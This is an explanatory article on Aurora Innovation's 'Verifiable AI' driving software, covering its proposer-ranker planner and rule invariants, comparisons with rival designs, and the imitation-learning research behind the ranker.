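# Aurora's "Verifiable AI": combining learned driving with fixed rules in the Aurora Driver

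## What is Verifiable AI, and what is it an alternative to?

Aurora Innovation, an American developer of driverless trucks, calls the design of its driving software Verifiable AI. The software learns most of its driving from expert human drivers. Engineers add fixed rules that the learned part may not break, such as stopping at red lights. They also design the system to produce intermediate outputs with a plain meaning, such as the color of a traffic light or the likely next move of a nearby car, so that they can test each one separately. Most public technical accounts of the design come from Aurora itself.

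Chris Urmson, Sterling Anderson and Drew Bagnell started Aurora around the beginning of 2017. Urmson had led Google's self-driving car project, which became the robotaxi company Waymo; Anderson had run Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance program; and Bagnell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had helped launch Uber's work on autonomy (Korosec, 2017, *Aurora Is The Secretive Startup From the Best Minds in Self-Driving Cars*). Their product, the Aurora Driver, consists of the sensors, computers, software and data services that drive a truck. In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Aurora said it launched driverless commercial trucking in 2025.

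In a company blog post of June 2024, *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) defined Verifiable AI as the combination of modern machine learning with "invariants", meaning rules that the system satisfies at all times. Three more posts followed that year. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, added testable intermediate outputs, which he calls internal predictions. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explained that the software generates many possible maneuvers, scores them and follows the best, with rules applied in both the generating and the scoring. Anderson (2024), in *The Future of AI in Self-Driving*, compared the design with two alternatives: hand-written rules, which he considers less effective, and an "end-to-end monolith", which he considers less efficient. In the 2026 letter, Aurora also applies the name to cloud software that draws maps.

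### Rules alone and learning alone

The older way to program a self-driving car is to write its behavior as if-then rules. Urmson uses a freeway lane change to show the limits of this method. The truck can move over if the next lane is empty, but not if a vehicle is alongside. The decision is harder when the gap is so small that the truck would cut into another driver's following distance. It then depends on factors such as whether that driver has slowed slightly to make room and whether the exit is close enough to justify a more assertive move. Urmson concludes that no simple set of requirements can express the right answer, so the system has to learn it from people who drive well.

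Few developers now dispute this. Torc, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that competes with Aurora in autonomous freight, gives a similar history of the field. Its own 2007 test car ran on if-then rules, and the industry's next generation of systems, which paired learned perception with hand-coded planning, could stall at a misplaced construction cone or worn-away lane markings. So the lane-change example is a good argument for learning, but it doesn't show that Aurora's kind of learning is better than anyone else's.

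Aurora argues harder against the pure end-to-end system, in which one learned model takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands. Urmson objects that a model trained to mimic people will mimic their faults. Human drivers commonly roll through stop signs, so the model will too, and the developer must then add code to the output that forces a full stop. Each additional bad habit needs another patch. Urmson likens this to whack-a-mole and expects it to end in code that nobody can maintain. Bagnell adds that Aurora has built, fielded and extensively tested fully end-to-end systems, though he gives no results from those tests.

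The stop-sign example is mainly a criticism of training by imitation. Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. A penalty for rolling through stop signs would counteract the human habit, but it would not guarantee a stop, and Urmson wants a rule that always holds.

An invariant, like a patch, is code that constrains a learned model. Urmson says the difference is that invariants are part of a systematic framework from the start, with engineers taking the hard rules from the traffic code instead of waiting for each failure. Bagnell gives a more technical reason. Engineers can write a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" only if the software has a meaningful representation of the roadway, so the fixed rules depend on the internal predictions. In a pure end-to-end system, such a rule has nothing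 to refer to unless the developer adds separate software to find the roadway.

### Alignment and the traffic code

Urmson presents the design as an answer to the alignment problem. Bagnell defines alignment, a term from AI research, as "the AI does what we want it to do". For language models, Urmson writes, this means giving truthful and useful answers that also reflect the developer's values, which developers have found very difficult. A chatbot that recommends glue on pizza does limited harm because the reader can ignore the advice, but people have no such chance to avoid harm when a self-driving vehicle veers off the freeway.

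Urmson thinks driving has an advantage over language models, which have no comparable rulebook, because lawmakers have already written down part of what people want from a driver. Aurora can encode the clear requirements of the Texas traffic code directly instead of relying on a model to learn them from examples. Since most rules of the road are shared across the United States, Urmson also expects the system to extend easily to other states.

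Urmson concludes from this that Verifiable AI "solves the alignment problem for self-driving vehicles", but the argument does not support so strong a claim. As he acknowledges, the traffic code does not settle how quickly to slow down when another car cuts in, and it gives little help with the small gap in the next lane. Those choices fall to the learned part of the system, where alignment depends on the examples and on how well the model generalizes from them. Bagnell is more measured, writing that data-driven techniques do most of the aligning and that many of the invariants exist for very rare events, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate, for which expert examples may be missing or wrong. A rule also acts only on what the system perceives, so software that must stop at every red light can still run one it has misread as green.

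### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Developers use "end-to-end" in two ways, which makes their disagreements hard to follow. Bagnell criticizes end-to-end systems in the narrow sense, where a single learned model with "undifferentiated internals" outputs vehicle commands. In a footnote he acknowledges a looser sense, in which "gradient signals are available through the entire system" even if the developer trains it with distinct modules and tasks.

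Training corrects a model using gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the error changes as each adjustable number in the model changes. If gradients can flow back from a planned trajectory (a path with its timing) through planning and prediction to perception, then training can use a poor trajectory to adjust the part that detects cars. Such a system is end-to-end in the loose sense, and it can still have separate parts with readable outputs.

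Torc's software is end-to-end in the loose sense. Torc calls it end-to-end and, in the same passage, divides it into perception, prediction and planning modules. A Torc event notice describes the architecture as "fully differentiable modular", which means that gradients can pass through all of it. Aurora's objections to models that aren't divided into parts do not apply to a system like this.

### The case for a single network

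Tesla defends something much closer to the narrow sense. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of the company's AI team, describes one neural network that takes in video from eight cameras, the car's speed, audio and navigation instructions, and returns the next steering and acceleration. His main argument is that a perception module that passes a summary of the scene to a planner discards detail and uncertainty, and engineers cannot know in advance which details will matter. In one of his clips, a car waits for a line of chickens to cross, including a straggler. In another, geese stand still on the road, and the car backs up and goes around them. The useful cue is how the birds move their legs, and Elluswamy doubts that anyone would sensibly build a "chicken leg detector" to report it.

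In another of his examples, two fixed rules conflict. A car should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, and a developer might add a rule to avoid puddles. If avoiding a puddle means entering the oncoming lane, the right choice depends on whether a vehicle is coming and whether the car can see far enough to know. Aurora could reply that it reserves invariants for clear requirements and leaves such trade-offs to learning, but it would still have to decide which requirements are clear enough and write in their exceptions.

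Elluswamy adds that a single network responds in a predictable time and that its developer can improve it by adding data and computing power. Urmson cites the same "bitter lesson", the finding that data-centric systems overtake hand-engineered ones as computing gets cheaper. The two companies therefore agree on the trend but differ on how much structure to keep.

Elluswamy responds to the charge that nobody can see inside such a network by saying that engineers can attach probes. Tesla's network can also produce a three-dimensional reconstruction of its surroundings or a written explanation, and engineers can use these outputs in training and debugging and detach them when the car drives. But a probe shows what information the network holds, and the steering command may not have depended on that information. This link is easier to test in a modular design, where the planner takes the prediction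 as an input. Bagnell leaves some doubt about how far Aurora differs, though, because he allows an internal prediction to be either explicit or held in an embedding, a list of learned numbers that captures the same thing, as long as it has a meaning engineers can check.

Elluswamy acknowledges that the network could easily learn false correlations, because by his rough count it receives two billion tokens, or small units of data, for every two numbers it puts out. He considers evaluation the hardest problem. Alex Kendall is chief executive of Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that attempts to join a rules-based system to a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds" or add cost and complexity. He also thinks it naive to expect that engineers could trace a complex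 machine's every action to a single line of code.

### Aurora's claims and its rivals' designs

Urmson predicted in 2024 that no driving system described as end-to-end would really be end-to-end once it was in use, because its developers would need some way to ensure alignment. The prediction is wrong if the term is used loosely, since Torc's modular software already qualifies, but it has some support if the term is used narrowly. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, told the news site Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) also notes that the standards Waymo favors would protect its head start, and treats the debate as open. Kendall's remarks partly support the prediction too. He says Wayve cannot simply add data and hope that errors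 disappear, and needs an architecture that is safe by design while remaining end-to-end.

Tesla may be a counterexample to Urmson's prediction. Elluswamy said in early 2026 that members of the public in Austin could ride in Tesla robotaxis with nobody driving and no safety monitor, and he attributed the driving to the single network. If that description is complete, the prediction has already failed. However, a conference talk is not enough to establish that no other code checks the network's output. The collision figures Elluswamy presented compare ways of driving Tesla's customer cars, so they do not measure the safety of the driverless service.

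Urmson also wrote that Aurora believes its approach is "the only safe and viable" one. Whether that is true depends on how broadly "approach" is defined, because other companies' designs share some of its features. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a model whose parts exchange both embeddings and structured information such as objects and road layout. Gradients flow through the whole model in training, and a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories it generates. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), from GM, describes learned encoders, readable outputs such as maps and the tracks of other vehicles, and guardrails that act on the planned trajectory. Agarwal argues, much as Aurora does, that guardrails around an otherwise opaque model are insufficient, because engineers still cannot easily inspect or validate what happens inside. Torc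 combines learned modules with hand-coded rules. It also advertises "A Verifiable AI stack" and makes the same whack-a-mole complaint about black-box systems.

All these companies combine learned driving with readable intermediate outputs and explicit limits. If Urmson meant this broad family of approaches, his claim does not set Aurora apart from three of its competitors, and Tesla's service at least casts doubt on his use of "viable". If he meant Aurora's particular version, Waymo is a clear counterexample on viability, because *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

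The designs differ in where they apply the limits. Aurora builds them into the generation and scoring of maneuvers. Waymo adds an independent layer, itself based on AI, that checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Torc runs rule-based models alongside the learned ones and arbitrates between them. The companies also disagree about how finely to divide the software. Aurora's Bagnell likes having small teams each improve their own predictions with whatever technique works best. Waymo prefers a few large models and now dismisses the industry's early collection of specialized ones as "modular spaghetti." At both Waymo and GM, the software passes along embeddings as well as readable outputs, so engineers can't check everything that shaped a trajectory by checking the readable outputs alone.

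Agreement among rivals is better evidence when they reach it separately, and GM may not have reached its view independently of Aurora. GM (2025) announced that Anderson, who co-founded Aurora and wrote the fourth Verifiable AI post, would be its chief product officer from June 2025. Bagnell had already called Aurora's design "compound AI" in 2024.

A similar design does not make any of these vehicles safe, either. Agarwal reports no test results, and Torc does not plan to launch its product until 2027. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure reflects its sensors, maps and operations as well as its software architecture. The figure also comes from robotaxis. Torc points out that heavy trucks take longer to stop and have less room to maneuver, so Aurora cannot use Waymo's results as evidence that its own trucks are safe.

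## How does the Aurora Driver combine learned choices with fixed rules?

One part of the Aurora Driver's software proposes maneuvers and another scores them, and the Driver follows the best one. Engineers call this a proposer-ranker design. The fullest public description is Bagnell's short 2024 post on alignment, so many details are unknown.

### One decision cycle

Each cycle starts with raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combines this data with a detailed map, the Aurora Atlas, to work out where the truck is and what is near it. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the range of the company's own lidar as more than 450 meters. A truck at 65 mph covers that distance in about 15 seconds.

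The software then proposes a broad set of possible behaviors. *Multistage Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Bagnell, Javdani and Narayanan, 2024), an Aurora patent application, describes one way to do this in stages. The software first forms strategies, each a set of discrete decisions about nearby objects, such as passing ahead of one car and behind another. Two options for each of ten vehicles would give 1,024 strategies, many of them nearly the same in practice. The method merges strategies that meet an equivalence test, then finds a trajectory for each remaining strategy.

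Next, the software forecasts how other road users would respond, and the ranker scores each proposal using a function that Aurora trains mainly on expert driving. The truck begins to follow the proposal with the best score, and a control system turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second as the sensors supply new information.

The Aurora Driver replans repeatedly, so the truck carries out only the first fraction of a second of each plan before the software plans again. If a car in the next lane speeds up instead of making room, the software can abandon the lane change in the next cycle. Replanning helps less once a heavy truck has started a maneuver that it cannot undo at speed.

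Bagnell compares the process to a language model choosing its next word. The proposals correspond to the possible words, and the scene and its recent history correspond to the prompt. But a language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, while the Aurora Driver has to construct new options for each scene. This difference matters for safety because the ranker can only choose among those options. If the proposer doesn't generate a good maneuver, the ranker can't select one.

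### Where the constraints enter

Aurora applies simple constraints when the software builds the proposals. The proposer generates only paths that a truck could follow with its actual steering, throttle and brakes. Bagnell calls this "correctness by construction" and likens it to considering only grammatical answers to a question in English.

More complex requirements apply at the ranking stage. Bagnell's example is that the truck should not avoid one expected collision by causing another. He says such requirements have proved hard to enforce while generating options, and points to image generators that draw people with the wrong number of fingers. The software also can't check whether a swerve will hit somebody until it has a complete trajectory and forecasts of what everyone else will do, whereas whether a path is drivable depends mostly on the truck.

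Bagnell does not specify whether breaking a rule disqualifies a proposal or only adds a penalty to it. If the penalty is 1,000 points, a proposal that breaks the rule will still win when every alternative is more than 1,000 points worse on other grounds. Disqualification prevents this, but it can leave a truck moving at highway speed with no permitted option. A ban on collisions could not work by disqualification alone. Aurora acknowledges in its safety report that some collisions will be unavoidable and that the truck may then maneuver to reduce the impact, so the software needs some way to compare bad options.

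### Why forecasts must depend on the truck's own choice

The older way to build a self-driving system is as a cascade, in which the software perceives the scene, forecasts what everyone will do, and only then plans. Bagnell (2021), in *Forecasting Part 1*, traces this order to vehicles in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, and argues that it fails wherever other people react to the vehicle.

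In his first example, a self-driving vehicle must decide whether to turn into traffic ahead of a driver named Alice, who would slow gently to let it in. A forecast made before that decision shows Alice continuing at her current speed, so the planner predicts a rear-end collision and rules out a legal and safe turn.

Bagnell's second example is a merge in which a good driver could go ahead of Alice or yield to her. In similar situations, expert drivers go first 80% of the time and yield 20%. Alice does the opposite of whatever the expert does, so a forecast trained on these recordings will give an 80% chance that she yields and a 20% chance that she goes first. Bagnell assigns a penalty of 100 to a conflict, in which both vehicles go or both yield, and a penalty of 0 to a smooth merge.

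| Truck's choice | Cost if Alice gives way | Cost if Alice goes ahead | Expected cost, forecast fixed in advance | Expected cost, forecast conditioned on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 0 | 100 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0 |
| Yield | 100 | 0 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 | 0 |

The 20 and the 80 are calculated from Bagnell's numbers, though he doesn't give them himself. They show how a fixed forecast makes two good choices look dangerous. The forecast contains two possible futures for Alice only because the expert had two good options. Once the truck commits to one option, the matching future becomes very likely and the other nearly disappears.

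A planner with the fixed forecast would still choose to go first, as experts usually do, because a cost of 20 is lower than 80. But if it assigned a cost of 10 to a third option, hesitating between the other two, it would hesitate, even though that is the behavior most likely to confuse Alice. Bagnell likewise writes that a vehicle with this kind of planner has to hedge against outcomes that cannot both happen. Ignoring the less likely future would also be unsafe, because the planner would then ignore other unlikely but important events.

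Aurora's alternative is "interleaved" forecasting, which takes place inside the planning loop. For each option, the software estimates what others would do if the truck took it. The zeros in the last column hold only if Alice always responds as expected. If there were a 3% chance that she would not give way, the entry for going first would be 3.

That residual chance is hard to estimate because the software has to learn what the truck's choice causes, not just what tends to accompany it. Suppose that expert drivers go first mainly when Alice has already begun to slow. Their recordings will show that she nearly always gives way when they go first, and a truck that learned only this association might pull out in front of someone who does not intend to slow. Bagnell recognizes a related danger, that a system trained on recordings of an unusually aggressive driver may learn that other people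 always make room. He writes that interleaved forecasting uses a form of causal reasoning, but he leaves the method to later articles and reports no test results.

Bagnell thinks advance forecasts can still be useful over short periods of perhaps two seconds or less, and for intentions that have nothing to do with the truck, such as a driver's plan to take the next exit. Interleaved forecasting requires much more computation and is harder to check against recordings, because they show how Alice responded to what the truck did, but not how she would have responded to the option it rejected.

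### What an invariant is

In a footnote to his 2024 post, Bagnell explains that Aurora's rules are often invariants in the computer-science sense. He defines an invariant as "a property that holds true throughout execution and is maintained inductively", and his example is that the truck won't leave the roadway.

An inductive argument for this rule has two steps. First, the truck is on the roadway when it starts driving. Second, if the truck is on the roadway at the start of a cycle, the plan the software selects will keep it there until the next cycle. Together, these steps imply that the truck stays on the roadway for the whole trip, however long.

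The second step is harder than it looks because a truck that enters a sharp bend too fast may still be on the roadway but have no drivable way to stay there. The software therefore has to ensure that the truck is on the roadway and has at least one drivable trajectory that keeps it there. It also has to prepare for a red light before the signal changes, since a truck traveling at 45 mph and braking at 3 meters per second squared needs about 67 meters to stop. A proposer-ranker design suits this kind of rule because each proposal extends several seconds into the future, so the ranker can reject one that would leave the truck unable to keep following the rule. Bagnell does not explain how Aurora handles this step.

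The invariants Urmson takes from the traffic code govern how the truck itself drives. Bagnell's rules for rare events cover cases where someone else breaks the code, such as wrong-way traffic or a driver running a red light. Expert examples of these cases are scarce, and a written rule does not depend on having many. However, engineers have to know the right response to write the rule, and Bagnell does not say what the rule for wrong-way traffic requires. Aurora also handles rare events by having staff label the preferred behavior in simulations of them.

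### What the rules guarantee

An invariant applies only to what the software perceives, so whether the truck follows it on the actual road depends on several other things being right.

In his post on transparency, Bagnell lists reasons a truck might fail to move at a green light: it did not detect the signal, misread the color, mispredicted another driver, or made a bad decision. The same list applies to running a red light, which is more dangerous, and the invariant prevents only the bad decision.

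The roadway rule depends on more assumptions, including that the software knows where the road's edges and the truck are, and that the truck can follow the planned path. Some of this knowledge comes from Aurora's map, the Atlas. Aurora wrote in February 2026 that its cloud software now builds parts of the Atlas with little or no human help. This speeds up mapping, but unless the truck's sensors or a reviewer catches a map error, the rule could treat the wrong area as roadway. Even with a perfect map, ice could cause the truck to slide off the roadway. Aurora deals with that hazard outside the planner, through an operating restriction against deploying its trucks on icy roads.

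A rule that the truck must stay on the roadway requires a careful definition of "roadway." After a serious fault, an Aurora truck may pull over and stop on the shoulder. If the roadway includes only the traffic lanes, this stop breaks the rule, so engineers must either count the shoulder as roadway or write an exception.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a wrong-way car is approaching in the truck's lane, traffic fills the next lane, and the only clear space is a field beyond the shoulder. Under a strict roadway rule, the truck could only brake, while under a rule about avoiding collisions, it might steer into the field. The patent document *Graph Exploration for Rulebook Trajectory Generation* describes a method that ranks driving rules by priority and chooses the trajectory that violates the lowest-ranked one. Nothing connects that method to Aurora. It also gives up part of what makes an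 invariant attractive, because a rule that the system will break to keep a higher one does not always hold. Bagnell's "often" leaves room for such rules, but he does not explain which of Aurora's rules the truck would break in a conflict.

A formal proof would make all these assumptions explicit. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the truck, its software and its surroundings, state the property they want, and show that it holds in every situation the model allows. For example, they might prove that the truck never leaves the roadway as long as its position error stays below 20 centimeters, the map is correct and the tires have a certain minimum grip. The proof would apply only when those conditions hold, and testing would have to establish how often they do.

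A design like Aurora's can let engineers verify some of the system's behavior without understanding the learned scoring function. If ordinary code rejects every trajectory that crosses the roadway's edge, engineers can show that the selected trajectory never crosses the edge as the software represents it, whatever scores the function produces. Combining the two methods has this advantage only if the rule disqualifies proposals rather than just penalizing them. This does not show that the represented edge matches the real one. Waymo's onboard validation also depends on an accurate representation, since it relies on structured outputs.

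Aurora does not appear to have published a formal proof covering the whole system or a complete list of its invariants. The 2024 posts and the planning section of the 2025 safety report contain only a few examples of invariants. Aurora writes in that report that it fuses "machine learning with formal rules", but a rule can be formal in the sense of being explicit without a proof that the truck will always obey it.

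Aurora bases its case for safety on tests and judgment instead. Engineers analyze hazards to derive safety requirements, then test the system against them. If the system fails a requirement, Aurora can fix the problem, reduce the risk or, with the approval of a board of senior leaders, accept it. Edge Case, a company that Aurora hired to review its safety case in 2026 and whose board includes Urmson, examined a sample of the claims and evidence, which does not prove that a rule always holds.

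### Signs of change since 2024

Aurora's patents suggest that learning has a large role in both halves of the planner. By October 2023, the patent and filings database CapEdge listed among Aurora's patents a method for training cost functions on manual driving data. *Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, an Aurora patent application published in July 2025, describes in its abstract a proposer that produces candidate trajectories and forecasts for other road users, and a ranker that uses both to order the candidates. Both parts are machine-learned models with the same backbone architecture, the main body of a neural network that turns raw input into features for later parts to use.

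The abstract does not specify whether a common architecture means two separate networks built to the same plan or one network that serves as both proposer and ranker. If they share a network, a mistake in it could lead the proposer to suggest a bad maneuver and the ranker to approve it, which would make fixed rules more valuable as a check. The abstract also does not specify whether the proposer makes a separate forecast for each candidate trajectory. If it makes only one set of forecasts for the whole scene, the merge problem from Bagnell's 2021 post could return, unless the ranker corrects for it.

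This arrangement no longer sets Aurora apart. Motional, a robotaxi developer, also describes learned trajectory proposals, a learned ranker and a transformer backbone. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models. Motional's ranker weighs safety, comfort and similarity to human driving.

IP Author's *Aurora Operations, Inc* lists the company's pending patent applications as of May 2026. They include a "Machine-Learned Yield Model", methods for generating physically realistic trajectories, and an "End-To-End Interpretable Motion Planner". The last title is surprising given Aurora's objections to end-to-end systems. Companies often patent methods they never use in a product, so none of these filings shows what runs on the trucks.

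Job advertisements circulating in 2026 suggest what Aurora may work on next. Aurora was looking for a technical lead to define its onboard planning models and train them with both imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could help in situations where expert examples are scarce, and Aurora would not have to remove its invariants to use it. Aurora also wanted a researcher to explore vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output actions. That job includes judging whether such models are viable for Aurora at all, although the advertisement also mentions rebuilding the architecture "from the ground up". The wording may not deserve close reading, since the advertisement gives "Aurora" as an example of a supercomputing environment, perhaps because its writer confused the company with the supercomputer of the same name. A third advertisement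 still describes the planning team's work as selecting trajectories in real time and building "verifiable AI systems".

Aurora (2026) announced in its second-quarter results that it had launched Aurora Driver 2, with new hardware and "advanced software", so Bagnell's 2024 description may be out of date in places. Adopting a vision-language-action model would be a larger change. Aurora could use one to propose trajectories and keep its rules at the ranking stage, but if the model sent commands directly to the steering and brakes, the ranker would have no set of trajectories to check.

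## What does Bagnell's research on imitation learning contribute?

Drew Bagnell co-founded Aurora after working at Carnegie Mellon University and Uber, and he still lists Carnegie Mellon as an affiliation on his papers. Aurora trains its ranker with methods that come largely from his work at Carnegie Mellon with students and colleagues.

### Why copying an expert goes wrong

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, in which engineers record what an expert does in each situation and train a model to predict the expert's action. In *Learning to Search* (2009), Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call ALVINN perhaps the best-known example. ALVINN, a 1989 system, used a neural network to predict a vehicle's steering angle from an image of the road.

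Cloning treats driving like photo labeling, even though a driving model's mistakes, unlike a photo labeler's, change what it has to deal with next. If a truck drifts toward the edge of its lane, where the expert rarely drove, the model has few examples of how to steer back, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "covariate shift". The 2025 textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* still covers it, along with a remedy that Bagnell helped invent.

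Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much worse than the expert an imitating model can perform. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert visits. The model's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². The T is squared because the model can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can spoil all the steps after it.

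With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the limit is 0.0001 × 100² = 1. If each mistake affected only its own step, the limit would be εT, or 0.01. For a task ten times as long, the two limits are 100 and 0.1. The larger limit is a worst case that some problems reach.

### Asking the expert again

The remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as a loop:

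1. An expert performs the task, and engineers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the model reaches.
3. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole set.
4. They repeat the second and third steps many times and keep the model that performs best in validation.

The model therefore learns from the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If its action differs from the expert's with probability ε in those situations, its excess cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. With u = 1, the limit for the numbers above is 0.01 instead of 1.

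This improvement depends on the truck being able to recover from a mistake. If it drifts toward a lane line, u is small because it can steer back within seconds, but once it has begun to roll over, it cannot recover and u can be as large as T, which gives the same εT² as cloning.

The comparison between 1 and 0.01 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because it uses the same ε for both methods. A DAgger model has to match the expert in a wider range of situations, so its error rate may well be higher. The full guarantee for the training loop also includes a term that shrinks only as the number of rounds grows. Its proof assumes a strongly convex loss (a bowl-shaped training objective with a single lowest point), which large neural networks generally don't have.

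Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A simple linear model set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it never fell off after 15 rounds.

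In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get free when right next to one.

Researchers can let a kart fall off its track repeatedly, but they can't let a half-trained truck drift across a highway to see where it ends up. The expert's job is also hard, because people struggle to say moment by moment how they would steer a vehicle they are not controlling.

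### When recordings are enough

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues asked when engineers can train a model without consulting the expert again. Four of the five authors, including Bagnell, worked at Aurora. The paper's first example is a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so a cloned model learns to predict each action from the previous one. The model scores very well on held-out recordings, but on the road, braking once by mistake leads it to predict more braking.

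The paper divides imitation problems by difficulty. In the easy regime, the model is flexible enough to reproduce the expert's behavior exactly, so engineers can drive ε toward zero by collecting more data, and cloning works. In the hard regime, the model cannot match the expert exactly, its errors lead to situations the expert never visited, and only further interaction with the expert helps.

The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these two. The model is still imperfect, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the model will reach. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the model visits a situation and how often the expert does. Cloning's excess cost is then at most CuεT or εT², whichever is smaller. With C = 5 and u = 1, the bound in the earlier example is 0.05. The paper's method, ALICE, aims to remove the factor C without asking the expert for anything new. In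 its simplest version, engineers run the model in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then give more weight to the expert recordings that resemble those situations.

The experiments were a weak test of ALICE because plain cloning from 25 expert runs came close to the expert on nearly all seven standard control benchmarks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, cloning scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. The largest gap was on Ant, another simulated robot, where cloning scored 3,353 against 4,186, though those scores varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding errors that practitioners see on real robots.

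They also speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications. That is plausible for ordinary lane keeping, where good drivers constantly make small corrections, but less so for emergencies. Suppose experts come close to jackknifing in one of every million seconds of driving and the model does so in one of every thousand. C is then at least 1,000, and the limit in the example returns to 1, the same as for plain cloning.

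### Learning what the expert values

Bagnell and his colleagues also worked on a different weakness of cloning, its shortsightedness. A model that predicts one action at a time has to include everything about the future in its description of the present. They instead learned a cost function from the expert and had a planner find the path with the lowest total cost.

Ratliff and colleagues call their family of methods LEARCH, for "learning to search". An expert draws a good route on a satellite image, and the software plans its own route using its current penalties for different kinds of terrain. It then raises the penalties for the kinds of terrain on its own route, lowers them for those on the expert's route, and plans again. If the expert goes around a patch of bushes and the software's route goes through it, the penalty for bushes rises. In training, the software also artificially lowers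 the penalties on routes that stray from the expert's, so that the expert's route must have the lowest total penalty by a clear margin.

The researchers used LEARCH on Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that drove more than 600 km with the learned maps in officially monitored tests. On held-out routes, the learned map had an average error of 0.551, compared with 0.675 for one engineers tuned by hand. In two field comparisons, Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned map but accumulated 23% and 15% less risk, which the researchers estimated using Crusher's own perception system. These are good results for finding routes across open country, but satellite maps do not include other drivers who react to the vehicle.

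Learning costs or rewards from examples raises a problem of its own, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, including the expert's. Experts are also inconsistent, so there may be no useful reward that makes all their choices optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Bagnell co-wrote, dealt with both problems by making the reward predict probabilities:

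P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward)

If three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Better trajectories are more likely, but a driver who sometimes takes the second-best one no longer contradicts the model.

Training applies the formula in reverse to infer rewards from recorded choices. In Bagnell's merging example, where experts go first 80% of the time, the reward for going first must exceed the reward for yielding by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With many recordings, the software adjusts the reward until the average features of its predicted behavior, such as the number of hard turns, match those of the recorded driving. Many probability distributions would match these averages, so the method chooses the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those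 needed to match the data.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Given a trip's start and end, it predicted a route that matched, on average, 78.79% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.38% for a model that chose the fastest route. The best competing learned model reached 77.74%, so most of the gain came from learning a reward, rather than from this particular method. The task was only to choose streets, which is much simpler than controlling a vehicle in traffic.

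### Learning from comparisons

A person can also train a reward by comparing two options and saying which is better, even if neither is a perfect demonstration. The usual formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) set out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the probability that a person prefers option A to option B depends on the difference between their rewards:

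P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is about 73%. This is the maximum entropy formula applied to two options. If the person prefers B, training raises B's reward and lowers A's, and the adjustment is larger when the predicted probability of A was higher.

Developers of language models use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Bagnell writes that the first approach to learn a reward from preferences and plan to optimize it was developed for robots choosing paths over terrain, though he does not name the paper. Swamy and colleagues trace RLHF to a 2017 paper, and the robotics work began earlier. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) describes a method for finding costs that make the expert's behavior the best available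 plan. *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion* (Zucker, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, 2011) describes a related technique used to reduce the hand-tuning of costs for LittleDog, a four-legged robot.

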